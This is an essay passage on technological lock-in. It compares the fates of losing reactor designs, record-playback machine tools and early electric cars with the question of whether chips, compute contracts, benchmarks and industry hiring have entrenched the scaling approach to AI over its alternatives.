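Cowan also cites the load factor, the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all the time. Up to 1987, light-water and gas-graphite reactors both averaged 63%, and heavy-water reactors averaged 73%. At those rates, a 1,000-megawatt plant would produce about 5.5 billion and 6.4 billion kilowatt-hours a year, respectively. Heavy-water reactors did better partly because they can refuel without shutting down. Light water's tie with gas-graphite is a poor result, given that it had had far more money and practice.

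Cowan cautions that these figures ignore differences in regulation between countries. If each country counts as a single observation, light water looks much better, mainly because of Belgium and Sweden, though still worse than heavy water. The comparison is also out of date, because American light-water plants have run at around 90% of capacity since the early 2000s. Operators were able to fix much of what looked like an inherent weakness in 1987, but they did so with decades of experience that the rival designs never had. This makes it even harder to say how good the rivals might have become.

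Cowan doesn't claim to have proved that light water is inferior. He defines the superior technology as the one that would bring the largest net benefit if it were the one to survive, and nobody can measure that for a design that stopped at a prototype.

Other histories give more weight to the faults of the losing designs. The *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* emphasises that the US government built demonstrations of several designs and that some proved too difficult, less safe or uneconomic. If so, much of the narrowing from a hundred designs to one came from ordinary learning about which designs worked well. The pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights disputes that the designs were in a single race. Its article *Water vs. Gas Cooled Reactors* says the best reactor depended on what the buyer was looking for. Another, *The History of Light Water Reactor Market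 Dominance*, adds that each sale depended on local conditions such as the distance to the nearest coal, the price of land and the supply of cooling water. This is a reasonable description of the early sales, but if buyers' needs differed that much, several designs should have lasted, as the two cotton-spinning machines did. Instead, one design took most of the world market, which suggests that increasing returns outweighed the differences.

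Britain comes closest to an experiment, because in the 1960s its government chose a British design, the Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor (AGR), over American light-water reactors. The economist David Henderson later counted this among the costliest mistakes a British government had made. Soft Machines attributes the choice to Britain's own lock-in. The country had built gas-cooled reactors to make plutonium for bombs, and by the 1960s its engineers, factories and research all suited that technology. Some officials also distrusted the safety of light-water reactors, and the engineers saw the AGR as a step towards better reactors.

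The AGR's early construction went badly, but its later record is better than its reputation. Parliament heard in 1980 that Torness, a late AGR station, would cost £1.1 billion. Soft Machines finds this not very different from the final cost of Sizewell B, Britain's first pressurised-water power station. Each took eight years to build. Cowan notes that from the mid-1980s AGRs looked more reliable than other types. The losing reactors were viable, and a determined government could keep one going for decades, but there is no good evidence that the world would have been much better off with any of them. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, this is at worst a second-degree case, since the people who chose light water couldn't have known which design would turn out best.

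### Where the losing reactors are now

Heavy-water reactors survived in Canada. Canadian scientists had worked on heavy water during the Second World War, and the country had plenty of uranium but no enrichment plant, so a reactor that ran on natural uranium was more useful there than elsewhere. A state-owned company designed the reactors and Ontario's public utility bought them, which gave the design a home market that Westinghouse couldn't easily enter. The merits of heavy water alone would probably not have been enough, since Sweden, France and Britain each completed a small heavy-water reactor in the 1960s and none of these led to a fleet. Canada went on to export its design, and India built most of its own reactors along the same lines. On the five grades of survival, heavy water counts as a large niche.

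Gas-cooled reactors are returning to the United States in a newer form that uses helium and runs much hotter. In November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed the chemical company Dow to build four at a plant in Texas. Chemical Processing's *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit* reports that this was the first such permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years. Dow wants steam as well as electricity, so high temperatures are worth paying for. Dow has not decided whether to build the reactors, but expects them to start in the early 2030s if it does. In China, a demonstration plant of the same general type has been in commercial operation since December 2023.

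The molten-salt reactor has been absent for longer. Its fuel is dissolved in liquid salt, which expands as it heats up and so slows the reaction. In an emergency, the salt can drain into a tank without anyone's help. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran one for more than 15,000 hours in the 1960s (Morgan, 2026, *The Forgotten Fuel That Could Power Shipping's Future*). *Technology lock-in accidents*, a post on the blog Understanding Society, blames the industry and the licensing system for the reactor's disappearance. Regulators had written their rules for light-water reactors, so a developer of any other design faced at least ten years of licensing before it could sell a plant.

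The same post calls the technical problems "readily solved", which looks too optimistic. Hot salt is very corrosive, and Martin Rohde, a physicist at Delft University of Technology, says in IO+'s *The Netherlands to build first commercial molten salt reactor* (2026) that there is still little research on how the structures would hold up over decades. Thorizon, the developer in that article, aims to have a commercial plant running in 2034, but Rohde thinks 2040 to 2050 is more likely. In October 2026, Thorizon was only starting a programme to collect the corrosion data it needs to qualify its materials, according to World Nuclear News' *Thorizon, TNO launch MSR materials programme* (2026). Licensing rules may have kept the molten-salt reactor out of the market, but it was never a finished product.

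A technology that survives only in papers and old test results can be restarted, but slowly, as molten-salt reactors show. China has the only one to operate since Oak Ridge's, according to AVEVA's *China’s TMSR-LF1 fuses two nuclear breakthroughs in one reactor*. The small experimental reactor has also turned thorium, a metal more common than uranium, into usable fuel. American projects are at an earlier stage. Natura Resources plans a liquid-fuelled demonstration reactor at a university in Texas, and World Nuclear News' *Molten salt reactor gets US safety design approval* (2026) reports that the Department of Energy agreed to its safety design in July. Another experimental reactor, in Idaho, is meant to start a chain reaction in 2027. Its salt differs from Oak Ridge's, and its builders had to learn how to make the fuel. World Nuclear News' *US DOE funding to accelerate molten salt reactor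 development* (2026) reports that batches fell far short of their targets from 2020 until the team found an extra production step in 2024. The reactor needs more than 70 such batches.

Two related designs are now under construction. Kairos Power, which uses molten salt as a coolant but keeps its fuel solid, broke ground in Tennessee in April 2026, and TerraPower began building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming soon afterwards. Reuters' *US cost sharing thrusts next gen nuclear into construction phase* (2026) reports that Google has an agreement for the Kairos plant's electricity and that Meta has signed up for eight of TerraPower's units. At the Tennessee ceremony, a US energy official attributed the urgency to AI's demand for electricity and the return of manufacturing, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Kairos Power breaks ground on first power-producing reactor in Oak Ridge*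 (2026). The merits of these designs have been documented since the 1950s, but they are being built now because the government shares the costs and rich customers want more power than existing suppliers can offer.

### Machine tools and the machinist's skill

The reactor contest was about which machine to build. A contest in American metalworking after the Second World War was also about whose knowledge would run it. Machine tools cut metal into parts, and until then a skilled machinist had usually guided them by hand. Engineers found two ways to make the tool repeat a job by itself:

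- Record-playback: a machinist makes the first part by hand while the machine records the movements on magnetic tape. Playing back the tape makes further copies.
- Numerical control: a programmer works out the cutter's path from a drawing and writes it as a series of numbers, which the machine follows. Nobody has to make the part by hand first.

General Electric and a few other firms had working record-playback machines by the late 1940s, but numerical control became the standard. The historian David Noble gave the best-known explanation in *Forces of Production* (1984). The US Air Force wanted complicated parts for fast aircraft, so it paid MIT to develop numerical control. MIT demonstrated a milling machine in 1952. When few manufacturers wanted to buy such machines, the Air Force bought more than a hundred and placed them with its contractors. By Noble's count, the military spent at least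 $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959, while record-playback had no comparable customer.

Noble thought that managers had their own reason to prefer numerical control after strikes swept American industry in 1946. It promised to move decisions about the work from unionised machinists to programmers in an office, whereas with record-playback machinists would still have created the programs. On this view, numerical control won partly because of who would hold power in the factory, and not only because of its technical merits.

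There were good technical reasons to choose numerical control over record-playback. Record-playback can only repeat what a person can do by hand, and the Air Force's parts had curved surfaces that were easier to calculate than to follow by eye. John Parsons, the manufacturer whose idea led to the MIT project, had started out trying to shape helicopter rotor blades, for which he needed the positions of many points along a curve. Changing a design also meant recording the job again, whereas with numerical control a programmer could alter some of the numbers. J. Francis Reintjes, who directed the MIT laboratory for much of this period, gave the engineers' account in *Numerical Control* (1991).

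Record-playback probably would not have protected machinists either, because a firm that owned the tape would own a copy of their skill. In the 1952 novel *Player Piano* by Kurt Vonnegut, who had worked at General Electric, engineers record the movements of an outstanding machinist and then no longer need him or his colleagues. Numerical control, meanwhile, did not give managers the control over the factory that some had hoped for. Noble found that the machines still needed skilled people beside them, because programs contained mistakes and tools wore out in ways that no programmer had foreseen.

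Both accounts can be partly right, because they concern different users. Numerical control was better for machining the wing of a supersonic aircraft. A small workshop making simple parts in batches of twenty might have done better with record-playback, which needed no programmer and no access to a large computer. But hardly anyone paid to develop record-playback for such workshops, so the requirements of one very rich customer shaped the machines that everyone else could later buy. The evidence for harm is weaker than in the reactor case, because record-playback was never used on anything like the scale of Canada's fleet.

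Machinists later regained some of their role within the winning technology. Cheap microprocessors in the 1970s put a small computer on each machine, and Japanese firms in particular sold controls that a machinist could program on the shop floor. Record-playback also found a niche in robots. From 1969 the Norwegian firm Trallfa sold a paint-spraying robot that learned a job when a painter moved its arm through the motions. Manufacturers still sell robot arms that people teach by moving them by hand.

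### The electric car

In 1900 American factories made about 4,200 cars, of which 1,681 ran on steam, 1,575 on electricity and 936 on petrol. Electric cars were quiet and clean and started at once, while a petrol car needed someone strong enough to turn a crank, which could break an arm. In 1899 an electric car had become the first car to pass 100 kilometres an hour. Yet by the 1920s petrol cars had nearly the whole market.

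Electric cars lost largely because of the battery. A kilogram of petrol holds several hundred times as much energy as a kilogram of the lead batteries of the time, so the inefficiency of the petrol engine hardly mattered. Electric cars were slow and needed recharging after a few dozen miles, and most farms had no electricity. In 1912 Cadillac introduced an electric starter, which contributed to the electric car's decline by removing the need to crank a petrol engine by hand.

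Increasing returns widened the gap. Henry Ford's mass production lowered the price of petrol cars as sales grew, and by 1912 one could cost $650 when an electric roadster cost $1,750. More petrol cars meant more mechanics and filling stations, which made the next petrol car more useful. The historian David Kirsch, in *The Electric Vehicle and the Burden of History* (2000), argues that the outcome also depended on how companies organised transport. In the 1910s, for example, businesses in Hartford, Connecticut, could buy an electric truck without a battery and pay the electricity company to supply charged ones. For vehicles that stayed in town, this avoided the worst problem with batteries. The Hartford example suggests that electric vehicles could have kept a bigger share of city traffic, though not that they could have replaced petrol on long journeys.

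The losing technologies kept a few niches. British dairies used tens of thousands of electric milk floats, which drove short, slow routes with frequent stops and returned to the same depot every day. Electric forklifts did well in warehouses because they gave off no fumes. These niches kept electric vehicles in production for decades but did little to make electric cars suitable for motorways.

In 1996 Robin Cowan and Staffan Hultén asked how the electric car might recover after losing to the gasoline car. Lindberg, who applies their answer to reactors, writes that a crisis in the existing technology, regulation, and niche markets can each help. In 1990 California ordered large carmakers to make 2% of their sales there emission-free by 1998. General Motors produced an electric car, the EV1, but the state relaxed its rule, and the company withdrew the cars and crushed most of them. Regulation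 was not enough by itself because batteries were still too heavy and expensive.

The better battery came from consumer electronics. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries for camcorders in 1991, and makers of laptops and phones then paid for years of improvement. Tesla's first car, in 2008, ran on thousands of small cells like those in laptops. Subsidies in China and pollution rules in Europe and California then helped the car market grow large enough to drive down battery costs itself. The price of a battery pack fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024. According to the International Energy Agency, more than a fifth of new cars worldwide in 2024 were electric, including plug-in hybrids.

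Electric cars became serious competitors again about a century after they lost, once batteries had greatly improved. Their return therefore doesn't show that people had underrated the 1900 version. The main question about lock-in is whether good batteries could have been developed much sooner. A bigger electric-car industry would have had strong reason to look for them, but nobody knows whether the chemistry was within reach in 1930 or 1950.

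### What the cases share

Military buyers shaped the outcome for both reactors and machine tools. The Navy and the Air Force chose sensibly for their own purposes, and everyone else inherited the resulting technologies along with the publicly funded experience behind them. Cars had no comparable military backing, and the winner's early performance advantage is also clearest there.

Losing technologies survived where customers had unusual needs and could ignore the rest of the market. Countries without enrichment plants could use heavy-water reactors, which run on natural uranium, and dairies with short delivery rounds could use electric vehicles. These customers kept the skills alive but rarely paid for the research needed to catch up with the dominant technology. Money for a comeback tended to come from elsewhere. Demand for camcorders helped fund the lithium-ion batteries later used in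 electric cars, and technology companies short of electricity have more recently funded alternative reactor designs.

A crisis in the dominant technology has helped its rivals less than one might expect. Three nuclear disasters damaged confidence in nuclear power, and Lindberg thought that a further loss of confidence in light-water reactors would more likely end nuclear power than move buyers to another kind of reactor. Safer designs attracted large buyers again when demand for electricity rose. Supporters of safer AI designs may likewise find that a serious accident turns customers away from AI altogether rather than toward those designs.

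The electric car was out of the main market for about a century, and the molten-salt reactor has been out of it for more than fifty years. Ideas can survive such long absences, which is some comfort to a researcher who wants to keep one alive, but not to anyone who wants a safer kind of AI in use before the dominant kind becomes dangerous.

### Famous losers are not a random sample

These cases are well known because people found them surprising. Historians rarely write books about a technology that lost because it was worse. Suppose that 200 technologies have lost to a competitor and that 10 of them were as good as the winner. If historians write about 8 of those 10 and 4 of the other 190, someone who reads all 12 accounts will conclude that two in three losing technologies were as good as the winner, although the true figure is one in twenty.

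The choice of which cases to study can also hide good technologies. Of the roughly one hundred reactor designs of 1955, nearly ninety were no longer under serious consideration three years later, and historians have studied few of them. Some may have been excellent, but a design that was never built has no load factors to compare, so nobody can show that abandoning it was a loss. Upsets also become famous, such as the success of small Danish wind-turbine makers against large government programmes, and this makes neglected approaches seem to win more often than they do. A handful of famous cases is enough to prove that good technologies sometimes lose and sometimes return, but not to estimate how often.

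A fairer method is to list all the competitors at some early date and follow each of them. The American car market of 1900 is a very small example. Petrol cars won, and electric cars lost but later came back. Steam cars sold best that year. Like electric cars, they had loyal admirers and lost to petrol within about two decades, but they never came back. Their boilers needed plenty of water and time to heat up, and no other industry was likely to solve those problems. Anyone who cites the electric car as a precedent for a neglected AI method therefore needs a reason to think the method is in a similar position, for instance because other people are already paying to improve the component that limits it.

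## What entrenches the scaling approach

Google DeepMind's safety plan assumes that developers will go on building AI in roughly the present way, so Shah and colleagues had to consider what could prove them wrong. Scaling might stop working, or a different paradigm might replace it. They gave three reasons to doubt that a replacement is coming soon:

- The current paradigm has a head start in expertise and capital over any competitor.
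- While it keeps delivering progress, people have less reason to invest in alternatives.
- No alternative, mature or new, comes close to its promise or its rate of progress.

This is a forecast about what developers will do. It leaves open whether scaling is the best way to build AI, since all three statements could also be true of a field that had locked itself into a poor method. Shah and colleagues concede that the argument isn't decisive, and that they would have to rethink many of their plans if it failed.

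### How well DeepMind's premises hold up

Scaling has a head start over alternative approaches. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of training a frontier system grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024, or about 1,100-fold in total. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, grew about thirtyfold in five years. The teaching site Coursera had 6.8 million enrolments in AI courses in 2023.

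How much this matters to a rival depends on which part of scaling it gives up. LeCun's company benefits from much of the head start, because its world models train on the same kind of chips as LLMs and it can hire people who gained their skills working on LLMs. People who write rules by hand benefit from almost none of it. Course enrolments are weak evidence of a lasting advantage, because people can retrain.

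Shah and colleagues think that progress in scaling discourages investment in other approaches because unproven ideas are riskier and take longer to pay off, and because switching could leave companies with equipment and staff they no longer need. They raise the objection that if frontier systems keep needing exponentially more computation, and so more capital, a cheaper method will become more valuable. They still expect the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of research money.

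They don't explain why, but the falling cost of scaled systems is a plausible reason. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a rival that needs only a tenth of the computation today would lose its advantage in about 27 months if it didn't improve. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, said that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Customers who want cheaper AI can therefore often get it from the companies that already dominate. Rising costs matter more to people who can't compete at all, such as a university department with a few dozen chips, but these people also have the least to invest.

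Scaling has no close rival, but that is weak evidence about the merit of the alternatives. If scaling's head start and the lack of investment in alternatives have the effects Shah and colleagues expect, few alternatives will mature, however good they are.

The same reasoning would have failed badly in 2011. Expertise and attention in machine learning were then concentrated on statistical methods such as support vector machines, which sort examples into classes by finding the widest gap between them. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) recounts that neural networks had fallen out of favor because they were slow and hard to train. Two years later, research on them was growing rapidly. One big difference is that scaling has attracted promises of hundreds of billions of dollars for equipment, which support vector machines never had.

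### Chips that suit one kind of arithmetic

A method can also lose because no available machine runs it well. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the existing hardware and software rather than because it is better than other ideas.

Neural networks lost out to other approaches for decades. Researchers knew how to train networks with several layers by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors carry out only a few operations at a time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which chipmakers developed for video games, can do thousands of simple multiplications at once, and these make up most of a neural network's computation. Hooker gives the example of a Google team that used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

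AlexNet, the network that started the boom, contained little new theory. It won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs identify the objects in photographs. Koch and Peterson describe its design as nearly identical to that of LeNet, which LeCun had built in 1989. But GPUs let AlexNet's builders use 60 million parameters, compared with about 10,000 in LeNet. Video game players had paid for the development of GPUs, much as camcorder buyers had paid for the development of the battery later used in electric cars.

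Chipmakers now design chips specifically for neural networks. SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, notes on its blog that modern chips concentrate on multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) and the few other operations these networks need. AI methods that rely on other operations run slowly. Capsule networks, a design from 2017, were meant to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together. Hooker writes that they ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but poorly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. If a new method needs only a fifth of the usual arithmetic, but the chip does that arithmetic at a fiftieth of its usual speed, each run takes ten times as long, and most researchers would conclude that the method is inefficient.

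The transformer benefited from the same effect. Its predecessor, the recurrent network, reads a text one word at a time, so doubling the length of the text doubles the work. A transformer compares every word with every other, so doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. But during training a GPU can make those comparisons all at once, while a recurrent network has to finish one word before it starts the next. The transformer was therefore quicker to train, even though it did more arithmetic.

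Buyers can still choose among chipmakers. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. But these chips are all good at multiplying matrices, so competition among their makers makes scaling cheaper and does little to help alternatives like capsule networks.

Hooker put the cost of a new chip at $30 million to $80 million, plus two to three years of work. Even ten times that cost would be less than 0.1% of what Anthropic has promised to spend on computing. A large company could easily pay for a chip designed for a new method, but has no reason to until someone shows that the method works, and the people with the idea usually can't afford the chip they need to show this.

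Some alternatives avoid the problem of poorly matched hardware. A rules engine runs on an ordinary office computer, and world models and state-space models can use the same chips as LLMs. The problem is worst for methods that need a lot of computation of an unusual kind.

### Money already promised

In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, nearly all of it for computing power, equipment leases and data centres. The payments run until 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* lists the largest commitment as about $161 billion to lease equipment from Broadcom, a chipmaker. Google is due about $121 billion, SpaceX's AI unit up to $120.5 billion, and Amazon about $110 billion. Roughly $70 billion of the total is due within 12 months.

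Such promises hold a company to scaling only if it can't get out of them. In September, Anthropic told investors that about 80% of its $518 billion in commitments was non-cancelable or payable regardless of usage, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. If Anthropic uses less of Google's capacity than it promised, it must pay the difference. It could, however, cancel most of its agreement with Elon Musk's xAI with 90 days' notice.

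Commitments to pay for chips can deter a company from switching methods. Suppose a service built on a scaled model costs 100 to run, including 70 for chips that the company must pay for anyway, while a rival method that needs different hardware would cost 50. A new company would choose the rival method, but one that already owes the 70 would have to spend 50 to save the remaining 30, so it would keep the scaled model. Until its contracts end, it could also cut its price almost to 30, making it hard for a newcomer with costs of 50 to compete. The obligations to Google run until 2033 and those to Amazon until 2036, so this could delay a better technology by several years, though it probably wouldn't block it for ever.

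Anthropic has committed itself to chips, not to the transformer or to LLMs. It spent less than a third of its computing bill in the first half of 2026 on serving customers, and most of the rest on training, research and its own use of Claude. If a new kind of network ran well on the same chips, Anthropic could adopt it without wasting much. The need for revenue may restrict its research more, because a company with such large bills can't wait long for an idea to pay off. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the equipment, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue.

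A switch would also hurt suppliers and lenders. In October, Blackstone and three banks agreed to finance a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic, in a deal worth $63 billion. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover any gap between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and the equipment's sale price. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. The ratings analyst Andrew Giudici told Fortune that Google's TPUs, which Broadcom produces, are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer customers can use them (UA.News summarises the report). So if AI methods changed, the equipment most closely fitted to today's methods would lose the most value.

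Investors have become more cautious. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised at least $93.5 billion. The shares fell about 9% the next day, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 5.3% (Weinberg, *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom*). *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (The Korea Times, 2026) attributes the wider fall to worries that AI spending isn't producing returns quickly enough, and adds that many companies have postponed their share sales until 2027.

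More expensive capital can hurt alternatives to scaling, even though it ought to help cheaper methods, as DeepMind's counterargument implies. Anthropic's commitments don't shrink when its share price does, and a company short of money can cut speculative research more easily than a contract with Google. Alternatives also need investors, and a start-up without a product needs them more urgently than Anthropic, which had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the sale. The same sell-off has complicated fundraising for Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO*. Those companies also build large language models, but their difficulties show that a slump can hurt challengers as well as the leader.

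A long slump might help alternative approaches indirectly. If AI companies failed, their chips would come onto the market, and universities could buy computing power they can't afford now, though it would still be the kind that suits neural networks. So far, however, investors have only become less generous, since Anthropic was worth about 40 times its annual sales even after the fall.

### How leaderboards came to favor size

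Researchers decide which methods should get this computing power largely by comparing scores on benchmarks, or shared tests. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a benchmark consists of a task, a dataset split into training and testing portions, a scoring method, and a public leaderboard.

Koch and Peterson trace the practice to DARPA, the American military's research agency. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and funding for it mostly stopped until the mid-1980s. In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at DARPA, proposed a way to fund such research without having to trust the researchers' promises. Teams would compete to transcribe recordings they had not heard before. The most accurate program would win the grant, and all teams would have to share their methods.

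The first contest, in 1987, matched a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University against a statistical program from the company BBN. Linguists had dismissed the statistical method as "dumb engineering", but it won narrowly, and the next year it won easily against a larger field. Unlike hand-written rules, the statistical method could improve with more data and computing power.

For the next 25 years, leaderboards coexisted with a variety of methods. Data and computing power were scarce, so several kinds of program scored about equally well, and researchers also valued qualities besides the score. Many papers included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples. Later papers largely replaced the curve with a table of final scores. Suppose method P reaches 85% accuracy with a thousand examples and 88% with a million, while method Q reaches 70% and 95%.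 A learning curve shows that P is better with few examples and Q with many, but a table of scores from the full dataset shows only Q's advantage.

AlexNet's victory in 2012 was so large that it changed what researchers tried next. Bigger networks and bigger datasets reliably brought better scores, and other methods couldn't make as much use of either. Koch and Peterson estimated publication rates for different methods from 1993 to 2018 and found that work on deep learning rose sharply in 2013 while work on the others stayed flat, so the others' share of a fast-growing field shrank. They argue that when researchers need a record score to publish in the best places, the safest plan is to slightly improve the current record holder. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation at least guarantees some improvement, while intellectual breakthroughs can't be scheduled.

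This evidence shows that the field narrowed, but it doesn't isolate the effect of benchmarks. Support vector machines may have declined because they were worse at recognising photographs, which would have counted against them under any system of evaluation. Benchmarks also helped unpopular approaches. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the researchers interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thinks deep learning carried so much stigma that it might have taken many more years to be accepted without ImageNet. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because reusing public test sets worked even though, by the usual rules of statistics, it shouldn't have.

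A leaderboard therefore holds back methods that aren't good enough yet and methods whose merits it doesn't measure, such as being easy for a person to check, but not a rival that already scores well on it. Scores are also less reliable than they look. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that the field should judge work by its ideas, cites findings that a method's rank often depends on the choice of test, and that random variation between runs can be larger than the reported improvement. A good method can score badly by chance, and, as in Cowan's model, researchers may never go back to check.

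### What persistence cost researchers

The rise of deep learning can also be used to measure how much a researcher loses by sticking with earlier work. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) identified 5,359 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the leading machine-learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. They tracked their papers at the two conferences from 2003 to 2022.

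For each year, a language model compared the titles and abstracts of a researcher's new papers with those of their earlier ones and gave a persistence score from 0 to 100. The average was about 41. Bao and colleagues measured output as the number of papers that year, and impact as each paper's citation percentile among papers from the same conference and year.

Their regression compares each researcher with themselves in other years. It also adjusts for general changes over time, the previous year's results, how many co-authors a researcher had, how well they knew each other, and how often others cited them.

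| Association with 10 more points of persistence | Before 2013 | From 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Citation percentile | about 0 | −1.8 |
| Papers per year | +0.23 | +0.28 |

The new citation penalty is estimated at −0.177 per point, with a standard error of 0.052, so it is unlikely to be chance. But the effect is modest. After 2013, a researcher with a score of 60 instead of 40 would rank about 3.6 percentile points lower and publish about half a paper more each year. The penalty was near zero from 2013 to 2015 and grew to −0.276 per point by 2022.

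The most productive researchers changed direction least. Each additional paper in one year was associated with about 3.2 more points of persistence the next year, after adjusting for co-authors and earlier citations. This may have been sensible, because sticking with familiar work kept their output high.

Some of the penalty arises because researchers who stay with a declining topic lose citations along with everyone else working on it. When Bao and colleagues compared papers only with others on the same topic in the same year, the penalty shrank by about a fifth, to −0.124. The rest could be because the persistent researchers' work was less useful or because reviewers and readers preferred the new style, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

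The study has a more basic limitation as evidence about alternatives to scaling, because it measures whether researchers stick with their own past work, not whether they stick with a particular method. Someone who had worked on neural networks since the 1990s and carried on would count as persistent, while someone who moved from support vector machines to another statistical method would count as adaptable. The link with output may also be partly an artifact of the measure, because several papers show more of a person's interests than one does, which could make the match with earlier work look closer.

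Researchers who left the two conferences also drop out of the data. The impact regression with these coefficients covers only 2,739 people, because it needs papers from more than one year. The number of researchers in the group who published fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Bao and colleagues found that those who left tended to have published less and attracted fewer citations, but that persistence didn't predict leaving. They also matched 926 pairs of more and less persistent researchers who had similar records before 2013. The more persistent researchers published about 0.84 more papers a year. Their citation rank was only about one percentile point lower, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.34). Bao and colleagues don't present either result as proof of cause and effect.

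These figures suggest that established researchers faced only mild pressure to change direction. If career incentives leave alternative approaches short of researchers, newcomers' choices probably explain more of the shortage, because newcomers have no earlier work to protect and can go straight to the field with the most jobs. The study excludes them because it covers only people who had published by 2012.

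### Who owns the computers and hires the researchers

Most of those jobs are now in companies. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, found that about 70% of people with new AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in their sample of AI supercomputers in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. Koch and Peterson add that in 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion.

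People at Apple, Google and Microsoft told Koch and Peterson that the dominance of large companies had fixed the field's attention on scaling. Large companies can also support new ideas, since they can afford to test a strange one at full size, and Google's researchers invented the transformer. But François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, expected the field to look for new directions only when the present one stopped producing progress, and pointed out that a few billion dollars more could always buy some further improvement. Universities have limited freedom to dissent because many rely on companies for grants, trained models and access to computers.

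### Obstacles to using a rival and obstacles to finding one

Many of these obstacles would weaken quickly if somebody demonstrated a clearly better method. Soon after AlexNet, Google and Facebook hired leading neural-network researchers. Bao and colleagues found that the topics at NeurIPS and ICML grew steadily closer to those at ICLR, the deep-learning conference that LeCun and others had founded in 2013. Experts retrained, and the leaderboards drew attention to the new method. Investors would probably move quickly too. Companies with long contracts for the wrong chips would resist longer, but they could hardly ignore a better method once a competitor was using it.

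Other obstacles arise before there are results to show. Unsuitable chips can make a good idea look slow, and an early version may score too poorly for anyone to develop it further. Bao and colleagues also cite studies in which grant reviewers marked down novel proposals, even though journals tended to favor novel papers once the work was finished. A researcher with an unusual idea may therefore struggle most to get money early on, when it is most needed.

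The cost of a convincing test matters most. AlexNet's builders needed only two consumer gaming GPUs. A small test is enough to show that a method learns well from little data, but other advantages appear only at large scale. Shah and colleagues give an example from image recognition, where transformers overtook AlexNet's older type of network only when the training data far exceeded ImageNet's million or so pictures. A university team that compared the two on ImageNet alone would have reasonably concluded that the transformer was worse. Google's researchers had a much larger collection of pictures and found that the transformer did better when trained on it.

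Most organisations that can afford to test an idea at the scale of a leading system already have a successful method to improve. A grant to write more papers would be of limited use to an idea that might need such a test. A public funder could do more by offering time on a very large computer, or by paying for the chip or software the idea needs, before anyone knows whether it works.

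## Whether scaling wins on merit or on a head start

The chips, contracts and leaderboards that favor scaling would probably exist even if scaling were the best way to build AI, because companies would still buy equipment that suits it and researchers would leave weaker methods. Evidence that rival approaches face obstacles therefore can't show whether they lost on merit or because scaling had a head start.

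### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is the best-known argument that scaling wins on merit. Sutton looks back over 70 years of AI and concludes that general methods that use more computation end up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge.

The reason is the falling price of computation. Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years. It grows less than threefold during a three-year project, so a researcher who wants results by then will do better by building expert knowledge into the program. Over 20 years it grows about a thousandfold, and a method that can use all of that growth overtakes one that can't. Sutton adds that built-in knowledge makes a program more complicated, and so less able to use the extra computation.

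The essay's first case is chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. Researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess dismissed this as brute force, although Deep Blue also relied on grandmasters' advice about which positions were good.

Go took another 20 years, and early programmers worked hard to avoid search by using human knowledge of the game. DeepMind later ran something close to a controlled test of whether human knowledge helped. Its 2016 program first learned from games between strong human players. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, started with only the rules and played against itself. After three days it beat the 2016 program by 100 games to 0, though it also had a better neural network.

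In speech recognition, statistical programs overtook those that used linguists' knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers designed programs to look for edges or simple solid shapes, until neural networks learned more useful features from the pictures.

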